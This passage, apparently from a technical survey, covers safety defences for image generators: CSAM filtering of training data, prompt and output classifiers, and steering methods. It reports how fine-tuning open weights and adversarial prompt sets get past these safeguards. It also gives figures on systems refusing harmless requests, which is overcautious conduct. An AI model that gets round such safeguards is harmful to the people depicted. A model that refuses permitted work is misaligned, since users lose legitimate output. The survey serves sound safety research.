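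The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If each probability is 0.5, the score is 0.5³ = 0.125, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.73. A new combination can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though the model has been improving steadily at each part. Developers might also choose to remove one part from the training data instead of the combination, because if a model cannot produce that part at all, the score for the whole is zero.

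Large models combine concepts less predictably. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in new colours, but when asked for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or lighting instead. A developer cannot rely on failures like this, because nobody can predict which combinations a model will get wrong.

CSAM combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct, and a filter has to remove at least one of these from the training data. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two non-profit organisations, recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). A developer could also remove all people from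 the data, though few users would want a generator that can't draw them. OpenAI did this for a version of GLIDE, and its researchers could not get the model to draw a person.

### What LAION-5B contained

Stability AI instead removed the adult content. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a training set drawn from LAION-5B and filtered with a detector from LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to the model card on Microsoft's Azure site, the developers set the limit at 0.1, which they called conservative. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, defended the decision by saying that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model trained on both adult content and pictures of children.

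The strict limit also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledges in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Weeks after releasing version 2.0, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further to make version 2.1. Creţu and colleagues cite two studies in which version 2 models still produced explicit images, so the filter had not caught everything.

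The following year, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory became the first person outside LAION to check the dataset thoroughly for CSAM. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined hash matching with classifiers and searches for similar pictures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, this let the researchers work without viewing any abuse.

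Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION withdrew the dataset. According to Thiel's report, the pictures probably have some influence on models, and repeated copies could reinforce the images of particular victims. The report does not claim that the pictures explain why models can make CSAM, because models can also combine what they have learned about children and about sex.

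In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION compared the dataset with over 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had confirmed. It also removed about 65 million other entries that both its detector and a keyword search had flagged. A stricter edition leaves out 176 million entries and most of the adult content.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says this figure refutes claims of many thousands of links. It is an upper bound only for material its partners already knew about, because a hash list cannot match an abuse image that nobody has reported. LAION also used exact hashes, which change completely when someone resizes or re-saves a picture, so it could have missed altered copies of known images. Its more cautious conclusion, that current filters alone cannot guarantee a clean dataset, fits the evidence better.

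Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new release and asked for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn too. The company Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that week.

Some tools for detecting nudity have the same problem. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images, or other harmful images of minors, in NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train such tools. The centre looked only for material it already knew about.

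Large companies now scan their own training data for child sexual abuse images. In 2025, the American clearinghouse for such material received more than one million AI-related reports, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in its data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon says it deleted the images before training and that its deliberately broad matching produced many false positives. It could not say where the images came from, so the clearinghouse could not act on the reports. None of Amazon's reports concerned a generated image, although Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that press coverage had treated such reports as a count of AI-generated abuse.

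### Finding every child in a dataset

Hash lists don't help a developer who wants to remove all images of children from the training data, because most of these are ordinary photographs that nobody has listed. Creţu and colleagues therefore tested more than 20 automatic detectors. Some estimated ages from faces, some answered questions about the whole picture, and others searched the caption for keywords or had a language model read it.

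People had already labelled the test pictures, which came from Conceptual Captions 3M and from LAION-Face, a set of web pictures containing faces. A child meant anyone under 18, including children in paintings and in pictures that show only part of a body. The table shows the detector with the highest recall in each group, where recall is the share of child pictures it flagged. All figures are percentages.

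| What the detector used | Recall, Conceptual Captions | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Recall, LAION-Face | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Picture | 87.9 | 10.9 | 86.1 | 7.1 |
| Both | 93.9 | 35.0 | 92.4 | 13.3 |

The best detector missed about 6 per cent of the pictures of children. In a set of two billion pictures where 7 per cent show a child, it would fail to remove about 8.5 million of them. It also flagged more than a third of the pictures without a child, partly because its keyword search matched parts of words. A search for "brat", for instance, also finds "celebration".

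The most accurate detector for LAION-Face was too slow and expensive to run on all 34 million pictures, so the researchers used another detector for both datasets. Its recall on LAION-Face was 87.3 per cent. After filtering, children still appeared in roughly 2 per cent of the remaining LAION-Face pictures and 0.6 per cent of those from Conceptual Captions.

### Measuring how hard misuse remains

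A filtered model that produces a forbidden picture once in a million attempts is much safer than one that produces it once in four, but a test that only checks whether a model can produce the picture would fail both. Creţu and colleagues instead measured how hard it is to get such a picture, using a security game, a type of test borrowed from cryptography. An attacker receives a model, may alter it if the weights are available, enters a prompt and gets a picture. The attacker wins if the picture has the properties they wanted.

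Let r be the probability of winning with one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 0.25, the probability is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.944 after 10 attempts and 0.958 after 11, so an attacker needs 11 attempts to reach 95 per cent. If r is 0.01, the attacker needs 299. For small r, the number is close to 3 divided by r.

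Even 299 attempts may take less than an hour. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a period that would count as secure, such as 20 years, and check whether altering the model and making the necessary attempts would take at least that long. At ten seconds per attempt, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so r would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, the researchers want the alteration itself to take about as much effort as training a new model.

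### Results for hosted and open-weight models

Testing with real CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They removed children from the training data but left in adults wearing glasses. They trained models with the Stable Diffusion v1 architecture from scratch on each of the two datasets, with and without the filter. Human raters judged the generated images.

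An attacker who could only enter prompts, as with a hosted model, needed 9 to 12 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of generating an image of a child wearing glasses with the models trained on Conceptual Captions, and 7 to 9 with those trained on the larger LAION-Face. Filtering made success less likely, but an attacker could make up for this with a few more attempts.

Filtering changed the pictures more than it changed the number of attempts. Raters put the children's average age at about 7 or 8 in pictures from the unfiltered models and about 15 in pictures from the filtered ones. They counted a picture as a success if they were even slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses, so some successes may have been young-looking adults. A sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, but counting attempts alone understates the filter's effect.

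An attacker with access to the weights could undo nearly all of the effect of filtering. After fine-tuning on pictures of children, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model on Conceptual Captions and no more on LAION-Face. The average age fell to between 10 and 11. The researchers also adapted filtered and unfiltered models to depict particular children and found no significant difference between them, though they tested only three children.

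These experiments do not show whether the problem is filtering itself or only imperfect detection. To find out, Creţu and colleagues chose a concept that was certainly absent from the training data. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character, first appeared after the developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, and no prompt the researchers tried produced it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, by one researcher's count. A scrambled name gave a similar result, 85 of 100, so the Spanish word for a kitten inside "Sprigatito" does not explain the result.

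This is strong evidence that perfect filtering would not secure an open-weight model against fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about hosted models. Sexual content is more complex than a pair of glasses, so the real r could be lower. Some of the children left in the data may also have worn glasses, in which case the model did not always have to combine separate concepts. On the other hand, commercial models learn from far more pictures than these models did, and the same detector would leave more children among them.

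### What else disappears

Removing images of children also removes whatever tends to appear with them. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because nearly every playground picture that includes a face includes a child's face. The Conceptual Captions model was not affected, because more than half of its original pictures contain no people and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

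Filtered models could still draw mothers, but raters judged the mothers in these images to be older. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. A standard score for overall image quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer who checked only that score could miss this damage.

A more precise detector did not solve the problem. With fewer false positives, the ages of mothers and the style of images of women returned to normal on LAION-Face. But on Conceptual Captions, it reduced the number of playgrounds and made images of mothers more stylised, which the first filter had not done. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make missing concepts easier to generate but not to correct skews, because a filter that removes young mothers more often than older ones will do so at any scale.

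### The case for filtering, and why pictures may differ from text

Supporters of filtering argue that it acts before a model learns a capability, whereas later safeguards try to restrain or remove what the model has already learned. Experiments with language models support this argument. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats resisted attempts to restore knowledge of those threats through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened safeguards added after training but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

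More recent work suggests the same. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which undoing a data filter took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after training. One of these studies tested language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance in the unwanted subject more for larger models. The paper citing them leaves open whether either result holds for protein models.

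Neither result seems to hold for pictures. Ren and colleagues trained an image generator on 9 million photographs after removing artwork. They checked a sample of 10,000 by hand and found no paintings, and they used a text encoder that had never been trained on pictures. They then fine-tuned the model on between 9 and 50 paintings by a single artist. When people compared its pictures with those Stable Diffusion 1.4 made when prompted with the artist's name, 76 per cent preferred the fine-tuned model's version of the style. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style.

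Okawa and colleagues, by contrast, found fine-tuning "generally insufficient" to give their small models new capabilities. Those models could draw only circles and triangles, while Stable Diffusion could already draw cats, cartoons and glasses before it was trained on Sprigatito. A new visual concept may be easy to add when a model can already draw most of its parts. Dangerous biological knowledge may be harder to restore because it consists of many separate facts that a model cannot infer from a few examples. This would explain why filtering lasts for biological knowledge but not for visual concepts, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

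Filtering forces an attacker to make more attempts, which helps the operator of a hosted model, who can see every attempt. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on its own and call for research on how much it adds to other defences. They also suggest studying which pictures of children give a model the ability to draw children. If distant figures in a crowd contribute little, a detector could miss them without making misuse easier, and developers could concentrate on the pictures that contribute more.

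## Filters on prompts and finished images

Hosted services that make images through a chatbot usually have three checks. The chat model can decline the request, a classifier can block the prompt, and another classifier can withhold the finished picture. SpaceX says that Grok now has both classifiers.

### Refusals by the chat model

The chat model receives the whole conversation, including any pictures the user has uploaded. Its developers trained it to refuse some requests, and it generates a refusal word by word, like any other answer, normally without calculating a separate score for harm. It can also change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" trained to turn harmful requests into harmless ones, so the user may get a tamer picture.

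The model can use earlier messages in the conversation, such as one in which the user called the woman in a photograph his colleague. It cannot check whether he was telling the truth, and it has to judge the request before the image is generated. Prompts that a developer's program sends directly to the image generator bypass this check.

Refusals also stop people from getting pictures that the rules allow. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of image generation in the GPT-4o chat model, with and without chat refusals, on thousands of conversations in which people had tried to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI reports that adding refusals to the other filters raised the score for avoiding harmful output from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent but lowered the score for fulfilling permitted requests from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent. Refusals therefore cut harmful results by about a third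 and more than doubled wrongful refusals. Ordinary users probably had fewer requests refused than these testers did.

### Filters on the prompt

A prompt filter checks the text of a request before generation starts. The simplest kind looks for forbidden words, which is fast but ignores context. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for excessive refusal, describes a request for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, which two of the tested generators refused.

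Other filters compare meanings by converting the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) proposes comparing a prompt with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts instead of one forbidden concept at a time. A small additional network rearranges CLIP's embeddings for this purpose, so CLIP itself doesn't need retraining.

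Commercial services now also use language models for this check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that compares each request with the company's policy. If the user has uploaded a picture, another check examines the picture and the prompt together to catch harmful edits.

No prompt filter can examine the result, which can be explicit even when the wording is mild, as the I2P tests showed.

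### Comparing a picture with unwanted concepts

The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 checked finished images. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it did from the code.

The software first converts the picture into an embedding with CLIP's image encoder. The developers had already used CLIP's text encoder to make embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts. CLIP's training gives pictures and matching captions similar embeddings, so a nude picture should end up close to a word such as "nudity". The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity:

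cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the embedding of the picture, b is the embedding of a concept, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the picture is (3, 4) and the concept is (4, 3), the similarity is

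(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter replaces a picture with a black rectangle if the picture's score for any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

Three further embeddings represent children. When a picture is close to one of them, the software lowers the thresholds for all 17 concepts, so the filter blocks a picture of a child even if it resembles a sexual concept less closely than other pictures would have to.

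The developers published the embeddings but not the words they encoded, saying they wanted to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concepts were sexual. The filter had no violent concepts to compare images with, so it let violence through, and stricter thresholds would not have fixed that.

Operators often add separate checks for CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching for known material and a classifier from Thorn that looks for new material in uploads. Only the classifier could detect a newly generated image. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some classifiers are trained on real abuse material, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined detectors can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden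 or there is no explicit nudity.

### Moderators that apply a written policy

A newer kind of filter is a vision-language model that receives a picture together with written rules. OpenAI's current monitor, which is of this type, checks everything that goes into the image generator as well as the finished picture. OpenAI trained it to reason about the user's intent and the company's policies.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents SafeGuard-VL, a moderator whose verdict on the same picture depends on the policy it receives. Its developers trained it first to recognise unsafe content and then to reason about policies. An operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, without labelling thousands of new pictures. A life-drawing site and a primary school could use the same moderator with different rules about nudity.

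OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a flexible moderator that applies written policies to text, but reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning through a policy also takes more time and computing power.

In November 2026, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can make short animated pictures. Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that the movement can break a rule even if every frame is acceptable on its own. OpenAI made some restrictions stricter for animations than for still pictures, but acknowledges that such violations remain hard to detect.

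### Precision, recall and the threshold

Many classifiers give each image a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software blocks the image. Suppose a service generates 10,000 images, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a recall of 70 per cent catches 70 of the harmful images. If its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless images that it flags, is 2 per cent, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless images.

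| | Harmful images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 70 | 198 |
| Let through | 30 | 9,702 |

The filter blocks 268 images in all, so its precision is 70 / 268, or 26 per cent. Nearly three in four blocked images are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2 per cent. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because the filter classifies 97.7 per cent of the images correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would classify 99 per cent correctly.

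Precision depends on how common harmful images are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were harmful, the same filter would catch 700 and wrongly block 180, and its precision would be 80 per cent. Researchers usually test filters on collections with many harmful images, so the precision they report tends to be higher than in ordinary use.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful images but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 images, 100 of them harmful. A lower threshold might raise recall from 70 to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 2 to 8 per cent. The filter would then miss 10 harmful images instead of 30, but wrongly block 792 harmless ones instead of 198.

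### What two filters catch together

For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden content. An AI grader classified 685 of them as breaking the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements. The image filter caught 598 of these (87.3 per cent) and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2 per cent). At least one of the filters caught 658 (96.1 per cent), and both missed the remaining 27.

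If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 20 images, or 2.9 per cent (12.7 per cent of 22.8 per cent). Both actually missed 27, which suggests that they overlook some of the same things but that each still catches many of the images the other misses.

In thinking mode, the two filters together caught only 87.5 per cent of the harmful images. But this mode had already toned down most of the requests, and 6.7 per cent of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0 per cent in standard mode. Harmful images that got past both filters therefore made up almost the same share of all images, 0.8 per cent in thinking mode and 0.9 per cent in standard mode. The filters may have caught a smaller share of the harmful images in thinking mode because those that remained were harder to recognise.

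When OpenAI tested again in September 2026, harmful images got through for 1.09 and 1.41 per cent of the test prompts with the two versions of Images 2.5, and for 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0. For Images 2.6, Arab 48 reports 1.72 and 2.14 per cent. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between successive models, so these figures do not show that the filters got better or worse. The test prompts were written to provoke harmful images, so the figures also do not show how often ordinary users receive them.

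The results for Images 2.5 also differ by type of harm. With Sunburst, the more detailed of its two versions, the filters blocked 89.1 per cent of the sexual test prompts but only 11.9 per cent of the hate prompts. Most of the hate prompts (87.7 per cent) led to pictures labelled safe. The labels were automated, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may contain errors. Human judgements would be a better test, particularly for hate.

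### Moderators compared with human judges

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested five open models with all external filters switched off: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and two models fine-tuned by hobbyist communities. A language model rewrote ordinary news captions as five kinds of harmful description. Eight people judged 1,500 of the models' images, with at least four votes on each. The sample included 250 images made from unaltered captions, and the judges considered more than 96 per cent of these safe on every type of harm.

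The researchers also gave the images to three automated moderators: OpenAI's free moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. Each unsafe rate below covers the 250 images made from prompts for that type of harm, while the moderators' results cover all 1,500 images. All figures are percentages.

| Type of harm | Unsafe rate | OpenAI, precision / recall | Rekognition, precision / recall | ShieldGemma, precision / recall |
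|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 89.2 | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 | 59.3 / 37.2 |
| Sexual content | 47.6 | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 | 10.0 / 20.1 |
| Hate | 46.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 6.8 | 22.4 / 56.0 |
| Stereotypes | 43.6 | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 31.7 |
| Self-harm | 34.5 | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 | 9.4 / 58.5 |

The unsafe rates include images that the judges rated only mildly harmful. Without these images, the rate for hate falls to 27.6 per cent, while the rate for gore is still 85.2 per cent. Comparisons between the five models are less reliable because each contributed only 50 images per type of prompt. For sexual prompts, FLUX.1-dev had the highest unsafe rate, 66 per cent, ahead of both community models, but the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

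Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that moderators have high precision but low recall. This fits OpenAI's tool well for sexual content and self-harm, and Rekognition for hate, though Rekognition flagged very few hateful pictures. ShieldGemma is different, because most of its alarms were false in every category except violence.

Some of the low recall comes from the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for every tool. They also calculated the probability that a tool gives a random harmful picture a higher score than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by chance. OpenAI's tool reached 0.95 for self-harm and 0.92 for sexual content, so a lower threshold would catch many more of these pictures. For stereotypes, all three tools were between 0.46 and 0.49, so no threshold would reliably separate harmful pictures from harmless ones.

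OpenAI's result for hate has a simpler explanation, which is that its moderation service scores hate and harassment only in text, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). For pictures, it covers sexual content, violence and self-harm. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the service's highest score in any category, so they measured whether a hateful picture happened to score high in another category. The category for sexual content involving minors is also limited to text, so a developer who relied on the service alone would have no image check designed for CSAM.

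Hate and stereotypes are also harder for people to judge. The eight judges agreed less about them than about sex or violence, and all had a Greek cultural background, so a moderator that disagreed with the judges may not always have been wrong. The researchers suggest that the moderators also did badly because they had learned mostly from real photographs, but they did not test the moderators on comparable real photographs to check this.

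Adversarial prompts lower the measured protection of filters further.

### Overblocking

Overblocking means refusing requests that the rules allow. Cheng and colleagues measured it with harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, such as crime in a video game. They gave five systems up to 1,800 of these prompts and a matching set of harmful ones. In the last column, a response counts as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

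| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 35.9 | 62.2 |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 82.5 |

In general, the safer systems also refused more harmless prompts. Language models wrote the prompts, and the researchers kept those that another AI model tended to refuse, so ordinary requests would be refused far less often. In the illegal activities category, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 per cent of the harmless prompts but only 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

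A low rate of overblocking can still affect many people. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week. If a filter blocked one harmless image in a thousand, it would block about 4 million a week. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not give an actual rate.

There is little evidence about which users are most affected by refusals. Cheng and colleagues sorted refusals by the subject of the prompt, not by user. People whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as crime novelists, game designers and artists who draw nudes, are probably affected most. The identity of the person depicted can also affect whether a filter blocks an image. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked eight of 15 pictures. It blocked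 none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", apparently because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the unwanted concepts.

Text filters can have a similar bias against whole groups. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation model may treat some mentions of demographic groups as signs of hate. A filter with this bias could refuse more harmless requests from people who write about their own religion or ethnicity than from others. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data reduced this bias in an earlier version but did not remove it.

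Developers have to decide how many wrongful blocks they will accept to prevent one miss. If p is the probability that a picture is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful picture through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking costs less on average when

p > B / (B + M).

If missing a harmful picture and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 49 times worse, the threshold is 0.02, and the operator should block even some pictures that are very probably harmless. This is a reason to set different thresholds for different harms, as Stable Diffusion's filter did for pictures of children. The rule only works if the filter's score is a realistic probability, and the person whose harmless picture is blocked may consider that mistake worse than the company does.

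Rewording prompts can reduce refusals, but it often changes the user's meaning. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48 to 2 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. A more accurate filter avoids this problem. Through its developer interface, DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DALL-E 3's language-model prompt filter, although they could not inspect either company's system.

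## Steering generation and training for safe output

Steering changes a picture as the model generates it, whereas a filter can only allow or block the picture. With steering, a prompt that would have led to a nude may produce a clothed figure instead. Developers can also train a model to favour safe pictures in general, without choosing one concept to remove.

### Subtracting an unsafe direction

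Safe Latent Diffusion, the defence that Schramowski and colleagues introduced alongside I2P, extends the guidance formula. To the two predictions that guidance compares at each step, it adds a third, made for a text that describes unsafe content. The standard text lists 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". The combined prediction becomes

e = e(x, no prompt) + w [e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt) − g]

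where

g = m [e(x, unsafe) − e(x, no prompt)].

The bracket in the second formula is the direction in which the unsafe text would push the image. The factor m sets how much of that push to subtract, separately for each number in the latent:

m = min(1, s · |e(x, prompt) − e(x, unsafe)|) if e(x, prompt) − e(x, unsafe) < λ, and otherwise m = 0.

Here s is the safety scale and λ is a threshold. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap at 1.)

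In the earlier example, the denoiser predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and guidance of 7.5 turned this into 0.95. Suppose the unsafe text gives 0.32, s is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. The difference, 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, is below the threshold. Multiplying its size by 1,000 gives 20, which the cap reduces to 1. So g is 0.12, and

e = 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20 − 0.12) = 0.05.

The subtraction has cancelled the prompt's effect. If the unsafe text had given 0.10, the difference would have been above the threshold and the result would have stayed at 0.95. The threshold is only a rough test of whether the image is moving towards unsafe content. For example, if the prompt had given 0.35, which is further in the unsafe direction, the difference would have been 0.03 and the software would have subtracted nothing.

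The first denoising steps set the picture's overall composition, so the software usually waits for a warm-up period before it starts subtracting. A longer warm-up preserves more of the original picture. A momentum term carries earlier corrections forward, which helps when unwanted content fills much of the image. The table shows the four recommended settings and the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, published in 2023.

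| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale s | Threshold λ | Unsafe rate on I2P (%) | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39 | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13 | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9 | 18.76 |

The classifiers' false-alarm rate was also about 9 per cent, so many of the pictures they still flagged at the maximum setting may have been harmless. The weak setting removed splatters of blood but could leave nudity in pictures that looked like oil paintings. The medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to add something closer to a dress. In a user study, people judged the steered pictures at least as good as the originals in about 63 per cent of comparisons.

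Steering of this kind works only if the model has learned what unsafe content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such content from the training data, but their results suggest that partial filtering does no harm. In their test with country names, steering cut the share of explicit pictures from 36 to 9 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 12 to 6 per cent in version 2.0, which had filtered training data.

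### Changing the prompt's embedding

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier, on the embeddings that the text encoder passes to the denoiser. The operator supplies a list of unsafe phrases, and the embeddings of these phrases define a subspace that contains every combination of those embeddings.

To find the words responsible, the software leaves out one token of the prompt at a time, averages the embeddings of the others and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace. If the distance is unusually large without a particular token, that token was pulling the prompt towards the subspace. The software then removes the unsafe part of the token's embedding p:

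p′ = (I − P) p

The matrix P picks out the part of p that lies in the unsafe subspace, and I leaves p unchanged. If the only unsafe direction is (1, 0) and the token is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). A second projection keeps the result close to the prompt's other embeddings, because blanking the token made images worse. The more the projection changes the prompt, the more denoising steps use the altered version. SAFREE also weakens some large-scale features of the image as it forms.

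Yoon and colleagues tested how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced nudity. Every set in the table except I2P consists of adversarial prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Test prompts | No defence | Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 47.9 | 28.2 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 74.2 | 38.4 |
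| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 83.7 | 58.5 |

SAFREE did better on every set and changed ordinary pictures less, but more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still worked. It also reduced nudity in Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. Its side effects were clearer when it was used to remove an artist's style. When SAFREE targeted Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised that style in 35 per cent of the pictures, down from 95 per cent, but its accuracy on other artists' styles also fell, from 95 to 85 per cent.

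### Suppressing features inside the denoiser

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can damage more than the intended concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations, the numbers passing between layers, as a sum of a few features from a large set:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the original list, z holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc, W_dec and b are learned weights. TopK keeps the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Because only a few features can be active at once, some come to represent something recognisable, such as a cartoon style.

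In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two autoencoders on activations from Stable Diffusion, one for styles and one for objects. They scored each feature by its share of total activation when a concept was present minus its share when the concept was absent. A feature with 8 per cent of the activation for cartoons and 0.5 per cent for everything else would score 0.075. During generation, the autoencoder sits between two blocks of the denoiser. When a high-scoring feature is unusually active, the software multiplies it by a negative number and passes the rebuilt activations to the next block. Developers can check what a feature responds to before they suppress it, which few other methods allow.

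A concept does not always correspond to a single feature. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises SAeUron for learning features without labels, which can spread one concept over several features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead trains the autoencoder to keep concepts apart. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), Xiahou, Qin and colleagues found that suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but that no single feature removed churches.

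Cywiński and Deja reported leading results for SAeUron on a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, and strong resistance to adversarial prompts. Xiahou and colleagues obtained much weaker results with SAeUron on SDXL-Turbo, a model that needs only one to four steps. When the target was nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches or parachutes, a classifier found it absent from an average of 43.7 per cent of one-step pictures, compared with 17.8 per cent without any defence. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the figure was 97.4 per cent, but the Fréchet inception distance reached 267, a sign of severe damage to the pictures. Xiahou and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their results may depend on how they adapted SAeUron to their models.

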